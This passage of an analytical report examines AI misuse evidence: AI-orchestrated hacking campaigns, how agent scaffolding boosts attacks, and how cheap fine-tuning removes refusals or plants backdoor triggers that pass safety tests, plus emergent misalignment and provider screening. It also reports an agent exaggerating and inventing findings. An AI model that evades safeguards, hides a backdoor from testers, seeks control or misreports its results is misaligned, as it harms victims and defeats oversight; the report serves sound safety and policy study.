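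Comparing the hacking cases in the September report with the 832 accounts shows the difference that selection makes. In most of the September cases, the AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. Most people behind the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare, and few used it to move through a victim's network. Both sets come from the same company, and their periods overlap by about four months. Hacking may have changed in the meantime, but a reader who saw only the September report would get a very different idea of the ordinary abuser.

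The cases are valuable as a record of what is possible. One suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. They ran many agents in parallel and saved their targets and instructions between sessions so that work could resume where it had stopped. Both groups used scaffolding, so the argument from the 2025 espionage campaign looks less like a generalisation from one event.

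Anthropic also tries to estimate uplift, meaning how much more harm the abusers did with AI than they would have done without it. It looks at the speed, scale and depth of each operation and concludes that single operators now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an informed judgement by investigators who saw the operations up close, but they had no similar group working without AI for comparison, and some of the abusers already had experience, stolen passwords or outside tools. Even a perfect estimate of uplift would combine the effect of the model's ability with the effect of everything the product added.

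All the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. In the whole report, Fable and Mythos-class models appear in only one case, which concerned illicit distillation. This is consistent with Fable's safeguards working, and Anthropic mentions those safeguards alongside the finding. But Fable was on sale for only about two of the months covered, and abusers may have had little reason to struggle with its classifiers while Opus was available. Some misuse may also not have been discovered yet.

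### From a list of cases to a rate

A single well-supported case in a misuse report can establish that somebody has abused a particular feature. The evidence is strongest when some of it comes from outside the company. For example, OpenAI (2025) describes banning accounts that overlapped with hacking groups already known to security firms. In at least one case, somebody had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address used to open a ChatGPT account.

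Misuse reports don't reliably show how often people abuse a feature, because companies don't catch every abuser and probably don't catch the same share in each product. Suppose a company bans 300 abusers on its API and 100 on its free tier. If it catches 60% of the abusers on the API and 10% of those on the free tier, the true numbers are 500 and 1,000, so the free tier has the larger problem despite having fewer published bans. Stolen API keys make abusers even harder to count, because their activity appears under a legitimate customer's name.

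When an abuser uses several companies' products, no single company sees the whole operation. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that one inexperienced hacker used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to break into 14 companies. If each provider had reported only the activity on its own product, readers might have counted two abusers, or attributed to one product what the hacker did with both.

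The reports contain even less evidence about what would have happened without a particular feature. The Japanese case suggests that a determined group carried on, and the romance scammers could probably have done more by hand, but these are guesses about individual operations. To learn how much a feature contributes overall, researchers would have to compare similar users with and without it.

The companies also have a stake in how their reports read, since describing a hacker made formidable by AI makes the model look powerful and describing a swift ban makes the company look careful. Anthropic's study concludes that defenders will need to use AI as skilfully as attackers do, which is sound advice that also promotes Anthropic's products. OpenAI's June report presents the company's work as building "democratic AI" and describes one of the propaganda networks as an attempt to damage OpenAI's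 own reputation. Since OpenAI also says that neither campaign in that report gained much of an audience, its decision to devote a whole report to them probably had something to do with their targets.

None of this makes the reports false, and some of their disclosures are inconvenient for the companies that published them. Anthropic had no commercial reason to disclose that four in five hackers in its study had misused its flagship coding tool. OpenAI repeatedly admits that its evidence of impact comes from the abusers' boasts.

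Both companies already know how many active accounts each product has and when they changed each feature. They could publish a table of confirmed abusers per 100,000 active accounts, by product, for the months before and after a feature change. The table would still miss abusers nobody caught, but it would show outsiders how common confirmed abuse is relative to each product's active accounts, which the case studies don't.

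## What do agent tools add to a model that is already capable?

Experiments can separate the effect of agent tools from the effect of the model by giving one model different tools and comparing the results. Misuse reports don't allow this separation. Most of the useful experiments concern hacking, where it is easy to check whether an attempt succeeded. Their results range from no clear effect to a twelvefold difference.

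### How an agent works

A program in the agent's scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools, then runs a loop. The model plans a step and writes a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then revises its plan and writes another request, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a step limit. A coding agent, for example, might run a test, read the error message, edit the code and run the test again. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a scaffold called ReAct that does little more than run this loop.

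People using a chat app can run each of the model's commands on their own computer and paste any errors back for the model to fix. Command execution removes that work. It also lets the agent use most programs that a person at the same computer could use.

Connectors let an agent use other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connectors in which each tool comes with a description of the inputs it accepts and the results it returns. A developer can attach a browser, a database or a security scanner this way without training the model to use it.

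Stored instructions are files that the agent reads at the start of a job or when they become relevant. They can supply know-how the model lacks, and they save the user from repeating preferences. A model keeps nothing between sessions unless its scaffolding saves it, so memory files hold what the agent has found so far. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a survey, credits loops, reusable skills and memory with turning "a stateless model into a sustained actor".

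A lead agent can also split a job among sub-agents that work in parallel, which saves time and gives each one less to read. Splitting the job may make the system more capable too. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a planning agent, built by Fang and colleagues in 2024, that handed work to specialised sub-agents. Together, the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws that single agents could not.

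### Same model, different tools

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect, from tests of AI attackers on 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 computers each. Claude Sonnet 4 worked with either a plain command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, or a toolkit also called Incalmo. It had five tries per network with each setup, and it succeeded on a network if it reached at least one important file or machine in any of them. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 networks with the command line and on 37 with the toolkit. A successful attack with the toolkit took less than an hour and cost at most $15.

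The Incalmo toolkit lets a model choose among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network, instead of writing every command itself on the command line. Ready-made programs carry out these tasks using a library of known flaws, and other programs keep track of what the agent has found. When Singer and colleagues removed the five broad tasks and left 19 narrower ones, none of the ten models they tried succeeded on any of ten networks. When they kept the broad tasks but cut off the model's access to the tracking programs, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

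So the toolkit supplied much of the skill. In another test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 could plan the attack but couldn't reliably carry out every task itself. It failed on all three networks when it used its own commands for all five tasks, but succeeded on all three when it took over only the task of moving between machines.

The toolkit would probably be less effective elsewhere than the 37 successes suggest. Anthropic, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon University, says in a summary of earlier Incalmo results that the researchers built some of the tools with the test networks in mind and that an attacker would need new ones for real networks.

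Both versions of Sonnet 4 were agents, one with a specialised toolkit and one basic, so the experiment did not compare an agent with a chatbot. A general coding agent such as Claude Code is closer to the basic version, which succeeded on 3 networks. The 34-network gap is therefore weak evidence of how much a company increases misuse by selling a coding agent.

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which stored instructions made much less difference. The experiment gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same MCP tools throughout and varied only the written guidance, from almost none to more than 4,000 lines. Across 15 hacking puzzles, the agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts with the least guidance and 39 of 45 with the most. The increase was 8.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.8 to +24.6), so the experiment can't rule out either a useful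 gain or a small loss.

Chacko and colleagues suspect that the guidance added little because the tools already showed the agent its mistakes. They also accept a simpler explanation, that the agent had little room to improve because it solved 78% of the puzzles without help. Instructions seem to matter more in some other fields. Chacko and colleagues cite a benchmark of 84 tasks, most of them outside security, on which instructions raised success by an average of 16.2 points but lowered it on 16 tasks.

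An attacker can also improve an agent cheaply. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of improving an open-weight model that initially solved 58% of a set of puzzles from a high-school hacking competition. Each used less than $36 of computing time. The most effective method let the model rewrite its own task description after each failure and try again, which raised performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline. Only one of the five methods, further training, changed the model's weights.

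Part of that gain comes from extra attempts, because the baseline had one attempt at each puzzle and the improved agent had several. Allowing several attempts is realistic when failure has no consequences, for instance when an attacker is studying a stolen file on their own computer. It is less realistic against a live login page that locks an account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues found that gains were much harder to get cheaply when the agent had only one attempt.

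Sophisticated scaffolding doesn't always beat simple scaffolding. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared them with the same models in its own simpler scaffolds. It measured how long a task each combination could complete, based on the time a skilled person would need, and found no sign that the companies' products did better. The tasks were general ones rather than attacks, but the result suggests that the commercial agents had no advantage that an outsider would struggle to reproduce.

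### When the model needs less help

A stronger model can do some of what a weaker one needs a toolkit to do. Anthropic compared two of its models on a simulation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. With only a command line, Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the computers it was supposed to attack. With the Incalmo toolkit, it took data from all 48 databases. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 got some of the data with only a command line, but in just two of five trials. On five of the nine simulated networks in the study, it still couldn't make meaningful progress without the toolkit.

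*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, found a similar trade-off among more recent models. Eighteen models attacked a defended network by issuing commands one at a time, with no toolkit. Their scores out of 100 combined progress through the attack with skill at finding software flaws. Claude Mythos scored 80 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13. Booz Allen then added an attack harness, its name for scaffolding built for hacking, and reports that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos.

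The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes this as software closing a 67-point gap. That claim is too precise, because Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness and few details of the test. The Next Web also points out that Booz Allen published the ranking alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. The finding fits the Incalmo results, but the missing score and harness description weaken it.

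In these experiments, scaffolding helped most when a model could plan an attack but kept failing at the individual steps. It may add little to a model that is too weak to use the tools or strong enough not to need them. An effect measured on a 2025 model therefore may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### More ability or less work

A tool adds ability when it lets people finish a job they couldn't have finished with the model alone, however long they tried. It saves labour when they could have done the job by hand, but more slowly. In the four-factor formula, added ability affects the chance of success, and saved labour affects the number of attempts. Novices gain more ability than experts, who mostly save time.

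The best evidence on novices comes from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 157 people, half of whom could use AI models from 2025. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

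RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with stalled programs.

This is good evidence that a person now needs much less skill to solve these challenges. It is weaker evidence about agent tools, because RAND changed the model as well as the product. The users also changed, from recruited participants to RAND's own researchers. To isolate the effect of the tools, RAND could give Opus 4.6 to one group of novices as a chatbot and to another group inside Claude Code.

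For experts, the main evidence concerns time saved. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that human operators spend hours or days on the steps of an attack and that some stages delay the rest. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4, with scaffolding, helped staff at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reconstruct a cyberattack in three hours. The laboratory estimates that this would otherwise have taken multiple weeks, but nobody timed a comparison team. An agent that speeds up one stage may also leave an attacker waiting on another.

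### What attackers did with agents

Anthropic has described four campaigns in enough detail to compare what the agents did with what people did. The earliest appears in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), and the next in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The other two, which Anthropic labels GTG-20006 and GTG-10007, appear in its September 2026 report.

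| Campaign | Organisations | Documented effect | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by one criminal, August 2025 | At least 17 potentially affected in a month | Theft of health, financial and government data; ransom demands from $75,000 to more than $500,000 | Directed the intrusions |
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, November 2025 | About 30 targeted | A handful of successful intrusions | Chose targets and approved major steps |
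| GTG-20006, linked to Russia | More than 20 targeted | Theft of email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records | Mainly adjusted the agents' stored instructions |
| GTG-10007, based in China | About 50 targeted | Theft of student data and a Southeast Asian government agency's citizen records | Built the workflows, used their output and took part in intrusions |

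In the August case, one person used Claude Code to search for weak points, break into networks and sort the stolen data. The agent also analysed victims' finances to help set the ransoms. A stored file gave the agent the operator's working preferences and a cover story that the hacking was authorised security testing, so the operator didn't need to repeat that story in every session. Anthropic reports the ransom demands but not whether any victims paid.

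In the November case, Claude Code did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers claimed to work for a security company and split the operation into small jobs for sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. In one sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did is strong evidence of saved labour. If people do 20% of the work and their time is the only constraint, the same team can take on five times as many targets, and at 10%, ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. An agent can also do a large share of the work without saving much time if it spends hours on dead ends. Anthropic based its estimate on the volume and speed of requests, which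 can't show how long the attackers would have taken without Claude.

GTG-20006 also seems to have used agents to save labour, because its members were probably skilled already. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group. Attackers normally have to spend time replacing malicious software once security companies can detect it, and GTG-20006 left that job to its agents. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, at least in theory.

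GTG-10007 used agents to keep work going while its members were away. Thirteen agents gathered public documents on a schedule, and another workflow searched network equipment for unknown flaws, finding more than a dozen possible ones in a month. The agents may have added ability as well as labour, since finding such flaws takes expertise. But the operators weren't novices, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

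### If a provider withdrew its agent

If Anthropic stopped offering Claude Code but kept selling the same models through its API, attackers could connect those models to other scaffolding, and several already have the skills to do so. The November group built its own framework around Claude Code, mostly by combining standard open-source security tools. According to Anthropic, free, downloadable agent frameworks now reproduce much of that design. A Russian-speaking criminal in the September report used an open-source platform of this kind to run unsupervised attacks on websites. Singer and colleagues have also published Incalmo's code so that defenders can test their own networks.

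METR's results also suggest that a replacement for Claude Code could work about as well, at least on general tasks. A state-sponsored group that lost Claude Code would probably need to do little more than some extra programming.

The November attackers chose a company's hosted agent when they could have avoided it, even though using it risked exposure, as the law and policy site Just Security notes. They must have found something in the product worth that risk, but it could have been the model rather than the agent. Their choice doesn't show that they would have given up, or even slowed down much, if they had needed to call the model through the API.

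Agent tools are more likely to make a difference for people with little skill. Sperisen and colleagues describe the new hacking ability as open to anyone who can install Claude Code, but say some non-technical users find even that daunting. Someone who struggles with a finished product will probably struggle more with a free framework that needs its own setup and an API key. That obstacle is shrinking, partly because chatbots can explain how to install things. Nobody seems to have measured how many novices would get past it. Guru and colleagues found similar risk scores across Anthropic's products, but they studied only people who had already been caught.

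A provider also has a chance to detect attackers who use its hosted service. Anthropic eventually detected the November campaign because it was long and persistent, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. But the attackers had already broken into some of their targets. In the August case, too, the operator had reached many victims before Anthropic banned the accounts. After studying its 832 banned accounts, Anthropic began developing ways to detect long autonomous runs and attacks that use connected tools. It hasn't published results showing how much earlier these methods would catch a similar campaign.

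But the provider gets most of this visibility from hosting the model, not from supplying the agent. The model must read each tool's result before choosing the next step, so the provider receives those results even when the customer wrote the scaffolding. The provider can also block requests. Singer and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's o-series or GPT-5 models with their own scaffolding because a safeguard in the public API stopped the models from carrying out attacks.

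A provider that withdrew its agent would therefore still see attackers who moved to its API, but not those who switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. Switching to an open-weight model has become more practical. In Singer and colleagues' 2025 tests, the open-weight models DeepSeek and Llama 3 couldn't issue commands correctly. In Booz Allen's 2026 test, about two-thirds of the models, including some open-weight ones, reliably broke into the defended network without any scaffolding. Booz Allen hasn't tested how much further the open-weight models would get with a good harness.

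## What can a customer change through a fine-tuning endpoint?

Unlike agent tools, a fine-tuning endpoint lets a customer alter the model itself, changing its behaviour through further training while it stays on the provider's computers. Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can try to train one this way instead of searching for wording that gets past the refusals each time.

### How hosted fine-tuning works

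The customer writes a file of example conversations, each pairing a request with the answer the model should give. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The customer uploads the file, chooses a base model and starts a job, which can take minutes or hours. The provider may screen the examples before training and test the tuned model afterwards. It then gives the customer a new model name to use in API requests, but keeps the weights.

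Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the training step as

minimise over Δθ: Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change. For each example i, p is the probability that the changed model gives the supplied answer aᵢ after reading the system prompt sᵢ and the user's message uᵢ. Training adjusts Δθ in small steps until the supplied answers become more likely. The formula has no term for keeping the model's other behaviour, so habits that the examples don't exercise, including refusals, can weaken along the way.

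Providers often train a small add-on instead of a full copy of the model. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a much smaller set of weights to work alongside the original ones. Google calls its add-on an adapter and lets customers choose its size, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. A larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data.

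Fine-tuning is only partly a product feature, because an adapter leaves the provider's base weights unchanged but gives the customer a model that behaves differently. For misuse, the location of each safeguard matters more than this classification. Training can change the model's tendency to refuse, because that tendency is in the weights. Classifiers, logs and account bans are outside the weights and can keep working on a tuned model if the company applies them to it.

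### Why a little training can undo refusals

A model learns most of what it knows from an enormous body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suspect that this safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes", because they could largely reverse it with very few examples. One of their attacks on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, took five updates to the weights.

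Their tuned models also complied with kinds of harmful requests that the training examples hadn't covered. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, takes this as a sign that fine-tuning removed guardrails and exposed behaviour the model already had. On this account, a model can become more dangerous without gaining new knowledge, and a few examples can be enough.

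Fine-tuning can also make a model better at a task, which is what most customers want from it. OpenAI's guide describes training a small model on a larger model's answers so that the small model does one task about as well as the larger one, at lower cost. An abuser could in principle do the same for a harmful task, but that would need many good examples, whereas weakening refusals needed only a handful.

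### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public endpoint and Llama 2 on their own computers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests across 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5. Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after tuning, so the prompt can't explain the difference in rates.

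| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 (7B), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that encourage obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → up to 87.3% | 0% → up to 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary public dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

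Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20. To their knowledge, none of their attacks triggered the endpoint's safety checks. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing them.

In 2023, fine-tuning on 10 examples was enough to remove most of a model's refusals, although Microsoft tells customers in its guide that 10 examples are too few to "noticeably influence model responses". The advice is sensible for teaching a model a company's writing style.

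Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, so a business with no wish to misuse a model may end up offering a weakened one to the public. Qi and colleagues give the example of an educational chatbot for high school students, whose developer might trust the original model's safety training and not test the tuned version. Someone could then abuse the chatbot without using a fine-tuning endpoint themselves.

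Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety unevenly, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more affected than other categories. A provider that looked only at a tuned model's average safety score could miss a large drop in one of these categories.

The rise from 1.8% to 88.8% does not mean that tuning increases misuse 49-fold. The 1.8% is for plainly worded harmful requests, and a determined abuser who met a refusal would try other wordings. If rewording already worked half the time, tuning would less than double the success rate, though it would also save the abuser the trouble of rewording every request. The grades also measure how badly an answer broke the rules, not whether it would have helped anyone commit a crime, and a weak model can comply fully without giving useful help.

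Both models are also long out of date, and providers have since added checks. But *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fine-tuning could still remove the safeguards of newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Narrow training, broad effects

In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning can do more than weaken refusals. Models they trained to write code with security flaws also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

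*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control from the original experiment. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. Both sets of examples contained the same flaws, so the misbehaviour depended on the code's apparent purpose and not on the flaws alone.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured. A model with weakened refusals does harmful things when someone asks, whereas emergent misalignment can appear in answers to ordinary questions. Its form depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful actions directly.

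Other teams have since reproduced the effect in several model families and sizes, even with extremely small adapters, but they disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists before tuning, which the paper associates with a persona. Blocking that pattern throughout training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned caused misalignment, which increased with the dose to as much as 45.4%. Because these interventions switched the behaviour both off and on, they are stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

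*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for parts that separately fine-tuned models have in common. Three of the five highest-ranked attention heads, components that move information between words, were in the same places in every model. Shared locations don't prove that the heads do the same job, which the study tests separately.

The effect may also be less stable than the early work suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it was very sensitive to minor features of the training data. Differences in answer length explained much of why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

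Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage from fine-tuning varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before tuning could predict some of this variation. This might eventually help a provider choose which questions to test.

Emergent misalignment is probably of limited use to someone who wants to misuse a model. A scammer needs a model that follows instructions, and unrequested harmful answers could be a nuisance. The larger risk is to businesses that cause the effect by accident and to the people who use their products. The effect also makes a provider's checks harder, because a screen for prohibited content may miss flawed code in the training data, and a test limited to coding would miss changes in the model's other behavior.

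### Screening and testing

A provider can screen the examples before training on them. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so better screening was possible in 2023. However, neither tool flagged the 10 obedience examples, which contained nothing harmful. A stricter screen could reject more borderline data, but it would also reject more legitimate data, such as hospital records or security companies' reports. Screening also requires the provider to inspect data that customers may want to keep private.

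Another option is to mix examples of good refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to their 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding ten to the obedience data cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. These are large improvements for little effort, but both models remained much less safe than before tuning. With Alpaca, adding 500 safety examples brought the rate down to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

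Providers can also test the tuned model before releasing it to the customer. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was its most advanced tunable model, describes checks before and after training. Microsoft rejects a job if the training data is too harmful. It then simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. The listed categories are violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. They don't include malware or fraud, two of the areas where training on harmless data most weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2.

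A tuned model can also pass a safety test and misbehave later. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. Its harmfulness rate on ordinary test requests was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have had little reason to reject it. The rate rose to 63.3% when the trigger was present.

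Safety tests can also reject harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a tuned model whose training data consisted of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. A model trained on one of the customer's earlier datasets had passed, but when the customer repeated that job with the same settings, the new model failed. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. One complaint doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows why a provider can't simply tighten its tests until no dangerous model passes, since stricter tests would also reject more harmless ones.

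Examining the data and the models together is more promising, at least in principle. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes an AI agent that reads the training data, questions the model before and after tuning, and gives the job a risk rating. Comparing the two versions helps because an absolute safety score mixes the effects of tuning with faults the model already had. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out this problem in existing tests. The agent could still miss a well-hidden trigger if none of its questions happened to include it.

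Classifiers that check live requests and answers can block a harmful answer even if fine-tuning has removed the model's own refusals, and they might catch a backdoor when someone uses it. If a provider runs strong classifiers on all its tuned models, the loss of refusals would matter much less than the 2023 figures imply.

The surest defence is not to offer fine-tuning for the most capable models. Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable, so an abuser who can fine-tune only an older model gets less dangerous help. The drawback is that legitimate customers can't adapt the best models to their work.

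### OpenAI's closure and what remains

OpenAI is closing its self-serve endpoint in three steps.

| Date | Who loses the ability to start new jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027, eight days after it stops accepting fine-tuning jobs. Customers who tune either model shortly before that cutoff will have little time to use the result.

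OpenAI's published timeline gives no reason for the closure. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company wrote that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" because newer models follow instructions much better and prompting is now cheaper and faster. Safety does not come up in the timeline, the quoted parts of the email, or the lines of the notice that a customer copied into another forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The closure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI considered its endpoint too dangerous to keep.

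OpenAI's restrictions on fine-tuning could still reduce misuse, whatever the reason for them. The first step shut out anyone opening a new account to tune a model, including people whose earlier accounts OpenAI had banned. It did not affect existing customers or anyone with access to their accounts. Abusers can also use one of the several large cloud companies that still sell fine-tuning.

| Provider | Models that customers can tune |
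|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, generally available since 20 November 2026 |
| Microsoft (as of May 2026) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini; GPT-5 in a private preview; several open-weight models |
| Amazon (as of July 2026) | Amazon's Nova and Titan models, Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku |

Microsoft's fine-tuning service overlaps most with the one OpenAI is closing. Microsoft says it will accept training jobs for GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and will run the resulting models until 14 October. Customers will therefore be able to fine-tune GPT-4.1 through Microsoft for at least three months after OpenAI stops offering this.

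The newest models are mostly missing from these lists. The only Anthropic model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Google offers tuning for a much more recent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, that tuning became generally available ten days after the newer and more capable Gemini 4 Carbon did. The launch notes for Carbon and two other Gemini 4 models released that month describe many functions, but not fine-tuning. These gaps limit what an abuser can do with a tuned model, even if the companies left them for commercial or technical reasons.

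Providers are also adding reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a rule for scoring answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Google Cloud offers this in preview for Gemini models. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* covers Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models. Screening only the example answers would miss a harmful goal written into the scoring rule, so providers would need to check the rule as well.

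### Laboratory results and real misuse

The evidence that fine-tuning endpoints can be abused comes from researchers who attacked them on purpose and showed that a small, cheap job could remove most of a hosted model's refusals. Their experiments didn't measure how many criminals have done this or what harm followed.

Company misuse reports provide little of the missing evidence. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts compared users of its chat app, API and coding agents, but had no separate group for fine-tuning. The hacking and fraud cases that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in most detail relied on other methods, such as agents, automated conversations and fake online identities. Those cases were selected for their novelty or detail, so they can't show that abuse of fine-tuning is rare.

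Fine-tuning requires an account, a prepared dataset and usually a payment, and the provider gets a copy of the data. An abuser who wants to avoid notice may therefore prefer to reword requests or download an open-weight model. But a successfully tuned model would keep complying with harmful requests, which would suit someone who plans to send thousands of them.

Providers could narrow this uncertainty by publishing how many jobs they reject, how many tuned models they later withdraw and how many of those cases they confirm as deliberate abuse. The last figure is essential because the count of rejected jobs would include customers like the one with the data analysis questions. It may also be the hardest to produce. According to Microsoft's description of its safety tests, the service keeps only the final verdict on whether a customer may deploy the model, which isn't enough to tell an attacker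 from a business that failed the tests by accident.

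## How do batch processing and rate limits affect misuse at scale?

Removing a model's refusals is most useful to someone with thousands of requests to send. Batch processing and rate limits partly determine how many they can send and at what price.

### Batch endpoints

OpenAI's *Batch API* and Google's *Batch API* describe batch endpoints much like Anthropic's, with the same 50% discount.

| Provider | Largest file | Delay | Quota for batches |
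|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 requests or 200 MB | Up to 24 hours | 2,000 new batches an hour; a cap on queued input tokens for each model |
| Anthropic | 100,000 requests or 256 MB | Up to 24 hours, usually under one | 200,000 to 500,000 requests waiting at once, depending on the customer's tier |
| Google | 2 GB | 24-hour target, usually much less | 100 batches at once; a cap on queued tokens for each model |

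All three companies count batches separately from live requests, so a customer who has used up one allowance can continue with the other. Offering a batch endpoint raises the total that an account can send, even if the provider doesn't change its ordinary rate limits. The batch allowance can also grow quickly. A new paying Google customer can queue 3 million tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 400 million after paying $100 and waiting three days.

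The batch discount is worth much more to some abusers than to others. Suppose a scammer sends 2.4 million chat messages, and for each one the model reads 2,000 tokens of earlier conversation and writes 100. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model on Anthropic's price list, that costs about $600 live and $300 in batches, so the scammer saves very little. But if an AI company wants 151 million answers of 2,000 tokens each from Claude Opus 5.5, the output alone would cost about $6 million live and $3 million in batches. Someone paying with a stolen card has less reason to care about either price.

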